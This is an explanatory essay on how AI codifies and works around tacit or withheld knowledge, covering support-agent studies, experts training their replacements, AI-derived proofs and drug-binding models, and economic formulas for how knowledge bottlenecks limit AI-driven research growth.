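Public tests of AI suggest that the spending has been uneven across the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 such tests with an official list of American occupations. It counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks appears in five or more test questions. By this measure, the tests cover 208 of 923 occupations, including 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells the material that would fill the gaps, and developers may have private tests and training data for many of the missing occupations. But those private collections probably also favour programming, where examples are plentiful and software can check the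 answers.

### Learning from the best customer-support agents

The best evidence that a model can pass on unwritten skill comes from a company that sells business software to small firms. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. An average chat takes about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what is wrong. The best agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution.

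The company bought an AI tool that gave its agents suggested replies and links to relevant technical documents. The tool's developer further trained GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on past chats labelled with how long they took and whether they solved the problem. The developer gave extra weight to top performers' chats. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents and three million of their chats. The company introduced the tool in stages, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, because its budget was limited and only two people ran the training sessions. Agents in the same team therefore got it at different times, and 1,636 had it by the end. The study compared each agent's change in output with that of agents still working without the tool, adjusting for the month and each agent's time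 in the job.

With the tool, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more, and the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents with the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. Managers chose who got the tool first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small randomised pilot and a check based on when each team started showed similar or larger gains.

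A tool that only sped up typing could also have produced these figures, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for signs that this one was passing on the best agents' habits. They measured how similar in meaning strong and weak agents' messages were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity stayed at about 0.55 without the tool and rose to 0.61 with it. For comparison, a strong agent's messages from before and after the tool arrived had a similarity of 0.67. Weak agents also changed their writing more than strong ones did.

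When the tool broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. This advantage grew with the months of exposure. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Breakdowns were rare, so these estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that agents had learned some of the skill from the model.

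The tool saved the most time on moderately rare problems. Agents already knew how to handle the common ones, and the model had little data on the rarest ones to learn from. A company's records are therefore most useful for problems that any one employee seldom sees but that come up often across the company.

Habits copied from the best agents are a good explanation for why the weakest gained most, but nobody knows how much of the 15% gain they account for. The tool also had GPT-3's general command of English, links to the company's documents and extra training in expressing empathy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not compare it with a version trained without the top performers' chats, and they call the evidence on similar writing only suggestive.

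*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results from a newer experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The company gave randomly chosen support agents an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. The agents became faster and their ratings rose, and the weaker agents again gained most. But customers came back with the same problem within three days as often as before, so the assistant seems to have improved how agents dealt with customers more than it improved their solutions. Alibaba's agents already had a searchable library of standard replies and procedures, which may have left little unwritten problem-solving skill for the assistant to pass on.

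In both companies, the quality of the best agents' work fell somewhat. Ni and colleagues found that Alibaba's top fifth received lower ratings and had more customers return, apparently because the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once. In the earlier study, the best agents adopted the suggestions as quickly as anyone else, but following them slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Later versions of the tool are trained on these chats and will have less to learn from if the best agents stop inventing their own solutions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it, but they observed the tool for only a short time.

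### Who should control codified knowledge

The support agents did not own their chats, and nobody asked the agents whether the company could use them. Their knowledge became the company's property as soon as a model could learn it from the company's records. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig examine what follows when this happens throughout an economy. In the full version of their café example, the chain has two managers and a headquarters. The three parties first agree on who will own the stores. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the profit according to what each could contribute alone or to every possible partnership.

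The answer depends mainly on two numbers. The first, λ, is at least one and measures how much more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters runs both stores together. The second, α, lies between zero and one and measures how much of that effort's value she could produce without headquarters. The rule for dividing the profit gives a weight of one sixth to her partnership with headquarters and one half to what she could do alone. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger reason to make an effort if

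λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the stores. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's first proposition is that central ownership produces more whenever coordination raises the value of a manager's effort by enough. If she could produce a tenth of the value alone, the increase has to be more than 30%.

Their second proposition covers Hayek's case, in which store managers can't pass on their local knowledge. Owning the stores then gives headquarters no extra reason to invest, so the managers should own them. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, the first proposition applies again.

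The third proposition allows for a headquarters that can't keep track of everything. If a chain has *N* stores and headquarters can process information from only *k* of them, central ownership is sure to produce more when

λ > (*N*/*k*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

With 100 stores and α at 0.1, λ has to exceed about 2.2 if headquarters can follow 50 stores, but only about 1.1 if it can follow all of them. AI lets headquarters follow more stores, so it favours central control even where the knowledge was already recorded.

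In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that headquarters staff hold much of the tacit knowledge. A franchise chain writes down its local procedures in a manual, but its skill in marketing and managing suppliers stays with head-office staff. If AI codifies that skill, a café owner may no longer need the chain. He adds that one person with AI can sometimes match a team without it. He also argues that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why control of powerful AI should stay limited to a few, given that computers and the internet spread quickly.

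Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the transfer can run in either direction, but expect the gains from coordination to favour centralisation where stores depend heavily on each other. Goldfarb's objection is strongest for skills that many firms share, since a model that anyone can rent will probably learn them. It is weaker for what a single chain knows about its own customers, which the chain can keep in a private model. Once that knowledge is centralised, an outside researcher needs an agreement with only one owner, rather than with hundreds of managers who each know part of it, but that owner can refuse her access to all of it.

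### Experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic about the experts. They argue that specialists who correct AI systems produce the data that will later replace them, which they call the Codifier's Curse. Their equation for the growth of knowledge is

d*K*/d*t* = δ(*A* + *K*ᵢₚ)(*T*ₙₘ + *T*ₘ) + β*T*ₙₘ

*K* is the total stock of knowledge, made up of public knowledge *A* and proprietary knowledge *K*ᵢₚ. *T*ₘ is the time people spend on work whose results a machine can measure, and *T*ₙₘ is the time they spend on work that still needs human judgement, such as deciding what to try or whether an answer is right. The first part of the equation describes ordinary research, where both are research time and δ is the productivity of that research. People use existing knowledge to produce new knowledge, so the same hours yield more as the stock grows.

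In the second part, the curse, software may record what an expert does whenever she uses her judgement. The rate at which it turns her time into reusable knowledge is β. If ten lawyers are each paid to spend 100 hours correcting an AI system's contracts, and the system keeps two useful corrections an hour, this part adds 2,000 corrections that show a model how to fix later contracts.

The equation simplifies a lot. In the second part, an hour of a novice's time adds as much as an hour of a master's, whereas the developer of the support tool gave more weight to the best agents. The first part includes only human research time, although AI now does a good share of the research in some fields. Nobody has measured β, so the equation is best read as a description of how extraction works.

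The other half of the argument concerns the supply of experts. Catalini and colleagues assume that people become experts through a mixture of study and practice:

d*S*ₙₘ/d*t* = δ(*T*ₑ)^γ × (*T*ₘ + σ*T*ₛᵢₘ)^(1 − γ) − *dS*ₙₘ

*S*ₙₘ is the stock of human experience, and *d* is the rate at which it is lost. *T*ₑ is time spent studying, and *T*ₛᵢₘ is time spent practising on simulated work, which counts for more as its realism, σ, rises. δ measures how efficiently people learn, and γ is the importance of study relative to practice. Junior staff have traditionally practised by doing routine work. Suppose AI takes over three-quarters of that work, there is no simulated practice, and study and practice matter equally. People then gain experience at half the old rate, and the stock of experience eventually falls by half.

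The support agents are a partial counterexample. New agents with the tool learned faster, kept some of the skill when the tool broke down, and seemed less likely to quit. But the company still employed them to talk to customers. If an AI system handled the chats itself, there would be no junior agents to learn the job. Catalini and colleagues cite evidence that demand for entry-level workers has already fallen in occupations exposed to AI, and they see simulated practice as the main remedy.

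A shortage of human experts slows progress only if AI can't do their work. Catalini and colleagues think people will still have to check AI's work, because an AI system that checks another may miss the same errors. This is plausible for a business strategy whose results take years to appear, but much less so for a mathematical proof or a computer program, where a mechanical check can catch an error whether a person or an AI made it.

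### When an expert gains by refusing

Catalini and colleagues think most experts who know they are training their replacements won't refuse, because someone else with the same skill would take the money if they did. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when everyone makes it.

Whether this is right depends on how many people share the skill. Let *P* be what a developer pays an expert for her help, and *L* what she will lose in future earnings once AI has the skill. Let *q* be the chance that the developer would get the skill without her, from another expert, from records or through practice in an environment. She loses *L* because of her own decision only if nobody else would have supplied the skill, so she sells when *P* is more than (1 − *q*)*L*. If the developer needs *m* experts out of a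 profession of *n*, the profession as a whole would gain by refusing when *mP* is less than *nL*. Each expert therefore sells, to the cost of the group, when

(1 − *q*)*L* < *P* < (*n*/*m*)*L*

Suppose 1,000 specialists would each lose $50,000 if a developer's AI learned their expertise, and the developer needs 50 of them to teach it. If each specialist thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer will find enough others without her, she will accept anything above $5,000. A civil rights attorney on the highest advertised rate would earn that in 12.5 hours. To cover the profession's total loss of $50 million, the developer would have to pay each of the 50 sellers $1 million. At any price between $5,000 and $1 million, the experts sell and their profession as a whole is worse off.

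The result is different for an engineer who alone understands a particular machine. If there is no other way to get her knowledge, *q* is zero and *n* and *m* are both one, so no price satisfies the condition. She sells only if the developer pays for her whole loss, and then nobody else is worse off. The dilemma is therefore most severe for common professional skills, such as drafting contracts or reading X-rays, and weakest for the local know-how that Hayek and Collins described. Experts with such know-how can hold out for a high price or refuse to sell.

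A café manager's bargaining position lasts only while her knowledge stays in her head. She can decline to explain her customers' tastes, but the till still records what they buy. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, managers agree at the start on who will own the stores, so in principle the chain could compensate a manager for giving hers up. An employer that already owns the records may see no reason to pay workers for them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these workers to invest less in their skills, which would leave less knowledge to codify later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to reward people for the training data they produce, since the top support agents supplied many of the best examples.

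Experts could try to bargain together, as Spirit's flight attendants did through their union. But Mercor can recruit lawyers one at a time, so a union or professional body would have to persuade nearly all its members to refuse. Developers could still hire retired experts or experts in other countries.

Some experts may lose nothing by teaching AI what they know. Ide and Talamàs model an economy in which workers pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues. If AI only gives advice, it helps the least knowledgeable workers most and competes with the colleagues they used to ask, much as the support tool did. If AI can also do routine work alone, total output is higher and the most knowledgeable people gain most, because they can direct many cheap agents. A leading surgeon or chip designer who expects to gain has little reason to withhold her skill, although the experts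 just below her may have more.

Even an engineer who is eager to sell her knowledge can't legally sell all of it. She may teach a model how to investigate a sudden rise in failures, because that skill belongs to her trade. But if she discovered at work that humidity was causing failures every August, that finding belongs to her employer, and her contract probably forbids her to reveal it. A developer that hires many former engineers can teach a model to investigate like an expert, but the model will still have to find the causes of particular failures itself.

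## Working around withheld knowledge

A newcomer that can't buy a company's records or hire its engineers may still be able to get the same knowledge another way. Suppose an AI developer wants to learn why the chip factory's wafers fail in August. Its AI could reason from published chemistry that moisture might react with a residue on the wafer. It could simulate the process at different humidities, or compare the factory's finished chips with patents and papers. The developer could also build a similar production line and vary the humidity until wafers failed. These methods differ greatly in cost and speed, and which ones will work depends on the field.

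### Deriving the answer by reasoning

Reasoning takes computing time, and its speed depends on how many attempts can run at once and how quickly someone can check the answers. Mathematics is an easy case on both counts. Its definitions and earlier theorems are public, and the answers follow from them without new measurements. The program Lean can also check every step of a proof written in its language.

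In 2026 OpenAI's system used these advantages to settle a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It proved that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how groups of AI agents worked on different versions of the problem, some trying to prove that a flow never breaks down and others trying to construct one that does. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that solution to other agents and concentrated on Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking the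 proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about a century of continuous work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars. People still had to confirm that the statement Lean checked was the one mathematicians had asked about, but nobody had to build an instrument or wait for a material to age.

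The agents' proof drew on other people's ideas but did not need a proprietary dataset. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to build a breakdown from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow. Their method could make the outside force irregular, but the official problem requires a smooth force. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI relied heavily on this work, as did a rival team that had not yet published its results.

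### The dispute over unpublished ideas

The rivals were Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster privately. By 15 August they had used several AI models to find a breakdown in the Euler equations with a smooth force. In Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Buckmaster said that he knew of almost nobody else pursuing this approach, and that the two had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. He said OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained its model on those sessions. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

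OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It initially added that it could not rule out, but thought unlikely, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a stronger statement from the next day: Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. That period includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the project.

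According to Scientific American, Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. That similarity is weak evidence that the agents learned the underlying strategy from private drafts, because they could have learned it from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. An independent investigator with access to OpenAI's training records could learn more, and Buckmaster has asked for an investigation.

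OpenAI acknowledges that unpublished work influenced its decision to start. It launched the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes. It then set its agents to work on every open problem on the list. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method, which Bubeck denies. But even a rumour that reveals no method suggests that an expensive attempt might now succeed, much as the first nuclear weapons showed later designers that one could be built.

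The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science, concluded that mathematicians have a reason to stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough to start thousands of AI agents working on somebody's problem. AI can work around much secrecy by reading what people publish, but this method would become less useful if people responded by publishing less.

### Simulating the answer

Like a proof, a simulation takes computing time, but it also requires knowledge of the laws that govern the process and enough about its starting conditions. Physicists know how gas flows through a chamber in the chip factory, but a simulation of the August failures would also need to include the residue that years of use have left on the chamber walls. The more detail the answer depends on, the slower the simulation runs and the more measurements it needs.

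Chemists face this problem when they estimate how strongly a potential drug will bind to a protein. The most accurate traditional method is an expensive simulation of the atoms' movements that starts from an experimentally determined structure. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, reports that its AI system IsoDDE predicts binding more accurately than this method, at a fraction of the time and cost, and without an experimental structure for each case. IsoDDE avoids much of the simulation by using patterns it learned from earlier experiments, so it needs training data that cover the relevant chemistry.

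Proteins are a middle case between mathematics and the factory because much of the experimental work on them is public. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures that laboratories around the world have contributed to since 1971. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many single proteins almost as accurately as an experiment could. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including drugs. The public archive has far fewer useful examples of these combinations, so drug companies have tried jointly training a model on their private structures.

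*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 protein–molecule complexes that were not in their training data. A prediction counted as correct if it placed the molecule within two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its measured position and reproduced most of its contacts with the protein. The less a complex resembled the training data, the less accurate the models were. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* puts their success rate at about 20% for the most unfamiliar complexes, and notes that industrial chemists often work on such targets and molecules.

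IsoDDE got about 50% correct on the most unfamiliar group, against about 23% for AlphaFold 3. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, which hosts a version of the benchmark, lists only 76 complexes in that group, so the improvement amounts to about 20 more correct answers. That is too many to attribute to luck, but 76 complexes are too few to represent all the chemistry that companies keep private.

Models trained on public data can also do well with unfamiliar molecules when tested on a single protein. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three such models on the viral protein Mac1. For 489 structures, the models put the molecule in the right part of the protein 90 to 92% of the time, compared with 80% for an older method that was given the protein's shape. Putting a molecule in the right area is easier than predicting its exact position, and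 a test on one protein can't show how the models would do on an unfamiliar one.

A newcomer also needs to know which predictions to trust, since each doubtful one requires another experiment. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, had seven models predict each complex 25 times. The prediction with the highest confidence score was correct 60.4% of the time, barely more than the 58.6% for a random choice. In about three-quarters of cases, the 25 predictions were either all right or all wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have changed the result.

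Broster and colleagues found that how closely a model's repeated predictions agreed was a better guide to whether the model was right than the confidence score. Given one case that the model got right and one that it got wrong, agreement ranked the right one higher about 87% of the time, against 76% for the confidence score. A company could use this measure, which requires no private data, to send only the doubtful cases to the laboratory.

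### Inferring it from products and papers

A published result can help a rival even if it leaves out the method. Isomorphic Labs released a 27-page report on its IsoDDE system in February 2026, but kept the system private and disclosed little about how it works. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* found that outside experts disagreed about whether private data had made the difference. Diego del Alamo, who works at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had tried hard to get access to companies' private structures, so outsiders could not tell how much such data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop a rival model, thought private data had not been essential, because his team was still making gains with public data.

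Isomorphic said it had used public and synthetic data and had tried to license more. It also said the versions it built for work with partners drew on different data from the version in the report. The best evidence on whether others could match Isomorphic's results without private data came five months later, when Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) described OpenDDE in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*. OpenDDE is an open model trained on public data, including structures that other models had predicted. On several tests of how antibodies attach to their targets, it came close to the accuracy Isomorphic had reported. On a set of newly published antibody structures, it got 66.4% right, compared with 51.0% for the next-best open model.

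Training OpenDDE took about 414,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised AI chip). At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $830,000. Training took seven weeks, and preparing the data took five. The team had no access to Isomorphic's methods, but it had other groups' published code and a target. A company that keeps its methods secret may therefore keep its lead for only a few months once rivals know what is possible, if they have enough public data to learn from.

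That condition may not hold for small-molecule drugs such as aspirin. Hua and colleagues do not claim that OpenDDE predicts how such drugs bind well, and they found that accuracy on proteins was a poor guide to accuracy on small molecules. They expect that improving accuracy on small molecules would take more small-molecule data and further training. So the quick catch-up on antibodies is weaker evidence about the drug companies' private collections, which contain many small molecules.

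Outsiders can also learn from the products themselves. A chemist can buy a drug and determine its structure, and an engineer can cut open a chip and measure its layers. This takes a sample and time on the right instruments, and how quickly it works depends on how many traces the manufacturing process left in the product. An engineer can tell from a finished chip which materials the factory used and roughly in what order, but seldom how long the factory waited after cleaning the chamber. Outsiders also can't study the wafers that failed, because those were never sold.

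### Repeating the experiments

If the newcomer can't reason out, simulate or infer the answer, it has to redo the experiments. That takes equipment, materials and people, and each test lasts as long as the physical process it studies. A more capable AI can choose better tests, but it can't make a seal corrode faster without changing the conditions, which may change the result.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, illustrates this with a simple model of research. At each step, an AI picks the best available idea with probability β, which stands for its intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas would work, its chance of picking one that works is

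π = β + (1 − β)*r*

Suppose a tenth of the ideas would work. An AI with β of 0.1 picks a working idea 19% of the time and needs about five tests for each success. With β at 0.9, it picks a working idea 91% of the time and needs about one test. A more intelligent AI avoids most of the wasted tests, but each remaining test takes as long as before. In Luuk's simulations, an AI that always chose the best idea needed about nine tests to finish in either a digital or a physical field. This took 9.4 units of time in the digital field, where a test took one unit, and 902 units in the physical field, where a test took 100.

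Luuk's AI tests its ideas one at a time, whereas a real laboratory can run many tests side by side. Suppose a newcomer needs *n* tests of length τ and has *m* test lines, and the tests have to come in at least *d* rounds because later ones depend on earlier results. The work then takes at least

*T* = τ × (the larger of *n*/*m* and *d*)

If the newcomer needs 5,000 one-week tests and has ten test lines, the work takes 500 weeks, or almost ten years. With 500 lines, it could finish in ten weeks if the tests were independent, but if they have to be run in 30 successive rounds, it needs at least 30 weeks. At $2 million a line, the additional lines would raise the cost of equipment from $20 million to $1 billion. Spending more on equipment can therefore save a great deal of time until the number of rounds sets the limit. After that, the newcomer needs shorter tests or a plan with fewer rounds,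 and a capable AI might be able to find such a plan.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed tests and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them. The aim was to lower the cost of making proteins, the active ingredient in many drugs, using the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture made protein for about 40% less than the best previously published method.

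That is an average of 6,000 mixtures a round, far more than a technician could prepare by hand in the same time. But each mixture needed hours to produce its protein, and GPT-5 could not use a round's results until the instruments had measured them. People still handled the chemical ingredients and improved the laboratory procedures. The result was also for only one test protein, and each new protein might need further rounds. GPT-5 improved on published science without a rival's records, but it relied on a laboratory that Ginkgo had spent years learning to run.

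Developing a drug takes much longer than making a protein. A company has to test a promising molecule in animals and then in people, and a trial that measures whether patients are better after a year takes at least a year. By February 2026, American regulators had not approved any drug discovered by AI. That is weak evidence about how good the AI is, because drugs often take around a decade to get from discovery to approval and most of these AI systems are newer than that. It does show that most of the wait remains even when discovery is faster. Better predictions could still save years if they prevented the failures that force companies to start again.

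### Going around existing firms

Some people who expect AI to transform technology quickly think it could bypass existing firms altogether. An AI could read the open literature, train its own prediction tools on public data and use robots to operate equipment made for people. It would not need to persuade hundreds of managers to share their files. It could build a prototype, and if the prototype could multiply, as an engineered microbe can, a small laboratory might be enough to start large-scale production.

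The newcomer also would not need much of what existing firms know. The engineer's feel for one unpredictable machine is useless to a factory that doesn't have that machine. A new factory that kept its air equally dry all year would have no August failures and never need to learn their cause. Industries spent many of their early years on ideas that later science has ruled out, and a newcomer can skip those.

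The objection is that a new factory's machines will drift in ways nobody has seen before. Its staff or its AI will have to learn about these problems by running wafers, which each take around three months to pass through a modern production line. The newcomer also needs a source of machines. Existing suppliers have decades of know-how about making them, so an AI that avoided those suppliers would have to recreate their industry as well. Laboratory robots can already move liquids and take images reliably, but a robot that can carry out any reaction a chemist might want is much harder to build, because the methods vary so much.

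New firms need permission for many activities too, such as building a chemical plant or testing a drug. Luuk added approval steps to his simulation of a digital field and found that they reduced the advantage of a highly capable AI over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The capable AI wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for approval took up a larger share of its time. The size of the reduction depends on the delays Luuk chose, but the advantage would shrink wherever an AI finished its own work quickly and then had to wait for somebody else.

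The argument for bypassing firms is strongest where an AI can test its ideas on a computer or in small, fast experiments, and weakest where it would have to rebuild a long chain of specialised suppliers. Where such a supply chain is needed, a rich newcomer may find it quicker to buy a struggling manufacturer than to start from nothing. The buyer would get the records and machines at once, and the engineers if they agreed to stay.

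## How much a knowledge bottleneck can slow growth

Even a very capable AI would not find a way around every secret at once, so research would probably speed up unevenly. Suppose a research programme takes 100 weeks, including 20 on work that depends on withheld knowledge, such as waiting for a company's records or learning a technique from someone who has mastered it. If AI makes the other 80 weeks of work ten times faster, the programme takes 20 plus 8 weeks, or 28, which is about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did the other work instantly, the programme would still take 20 weeks, so it could be at most five times faster.

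The restricted work now takes 20 of the programme's 28 weeks, or 71%, up from a fifth, although it has not become any harder. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that activities whose productivity hardly improves, such as playing a string quartet, absorb a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that what is essential but hard to improve may constrain growth more than what people are good at.

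### The elasticity formula

Adding up weeks suits a programme whose steps follow one another. In other programmes, plentiful analysis can partly make up for missing data, or missing data can hold up everything else. The elasticity of substitution covers all these cases in one formula. Let *w* be the share of research that depends on withheld knowledge, *m* the speed-up of the rest, and σ the elasticity. Research as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

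*G* = [*w* + (1 − *w*) × *m*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and the formula reduces to 1/(0.2 + 0.8/10), which is the same 3.6 as before. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes *G* = *m*^(1 − *w*). The same change then makes research 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times faster, and there is no ceiling, because a large enough *m* can produce any speed-up at all. When σ is below one, the speed-up can never exceed

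(1/*w*)^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives illustrative results for two values of *w*.

| Elasticity | 20% withheld, rest 10 times faster | Ceiling with 20% withheld | 5% withheld, rest 10 times faster | Ceiling with 5% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 5.4 | 125 | 8.5 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 6.3 | none | 8.9 | none |

With a fifth of research restricted, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the immediate speed-up by only 50%, but it raises the ceiling from 5 to 125. People who agree on what AI has achieved so far could therefore still disagree widely about its eventual effect.

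In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same ceiling to the whole economy. They suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy. Output would then rise by less than a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3, by half if it is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level if it is 0.75.

### Two numbers nobody has measured

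Nobody knows the elasticity or the share for withheld knowledge, so modelers borrow numbers from elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks, based on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They also cite the share of business income that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 even though computers have become vastly more powerful. An elasticity below one would produce this decline, because more computing is worth less and less when the things it works with stay scarce.

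*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites another review of the evidence, which gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines. If a fifth of research depended on withheld knowledge, the ceiling would be 3.7 at the bottom of that range and more than 47,000 at the top. None of these studies measured how easily a chemist can replace a rival's records with a simulation.

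The closest estimate for AI research concerns computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from how strongly this mix responded to prices. An elasticity that high would mean that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing power.

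Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the companies' biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. On this assumption the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, depending on this assumption. Some of the data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024.

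Even this method would not work for withheld knowledge, because it needs prices and quantities. A company that refuses to share its data sets no price, and nobody outside knows how much data it has. The Landsat images had a price, but it fell in the same year that the government let scientists share them. The study also counted published papers and did not measure how much work scientists had put into managing without the images.

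The share of research that depends on withheld knowledge is no easier to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar equation for technological progress, with an elasticity of one and a 70% share for thinking work. Leaving aside duplicated work and ideas getting harder to find, a 27-fold increase in thinking work would then make research ten times faster. The 70% comes from US National Science Foundation figures on how much research spending goes on labour, but company accounts don't record projects dropped because a rival held the data. A survey could ask researchers how many weeks they spent waiting for access or redoing other people's secret work, though it would miss projects that nobody proposed.

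Both numbers also depend on how long researchers have to adjust. If every company cut off outside access to its data tomorrow, many projects would stop immediately. A year later, some of the researchers on those projects would have found a substitute, so the measured share would be smaller.

### How the share could shrink

Reducing the restricted share can matter more than speeding up everything else. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely fast AI makes research five times faster if a fifth of research stays restricted. If researchers freed three-quarters of that fifth, AI only ten times faster would make research 6.9 times faster.

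The benefit of freeing restricted work also grows as the rest speeds up. Saving one week shortens the original programme by 1%, but a 28-week programme by 3.6%. The economist Coey (2025) argues more generally that ways of producing things are not fixed, and that when one sector becomes far more productive than another, people have a strong incentive to find substitutes for what the slow sector makes. For withheld knowledge, the substitutes are the simulations, inferences and repeated experiments that a newcomer can use when an owner refuses to sell.

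Knowledge can also leak. Erdil and Besiroglu recall that England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway from the 1780s on, and by the 1840s the government had given up. The episode suggests that secrets become harder to keep as they become more valuable. But England was trying to guard the methods of whole industries, which thousands of people knew, while a chipmaker has to guard only its own servers and staff.

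Some restricted work will go faster if more people or AI systems work on it. When AI takes over the other tasks, the researchers who used to do them can help. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this in their version of the formula, where *f* is the share of tasks that AI can't do. If AI has made the other tasks infinitely productive and everybody has moved to the remaining ones, output can rise by a factor of

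(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

With *f* at a fifth and an elasticity of 0.5, this gives 25 instead of 5, because five times as much effort goes into each remaining task. With *f* at a tenth, it gives 100. This higher ceiling is reasonable for work such as cleaning old records or negotiating with hundreds of data owners. It is too optimistic if everything depends on one owner who firmly refuses, because adding negotiators would not change the owner's mind.

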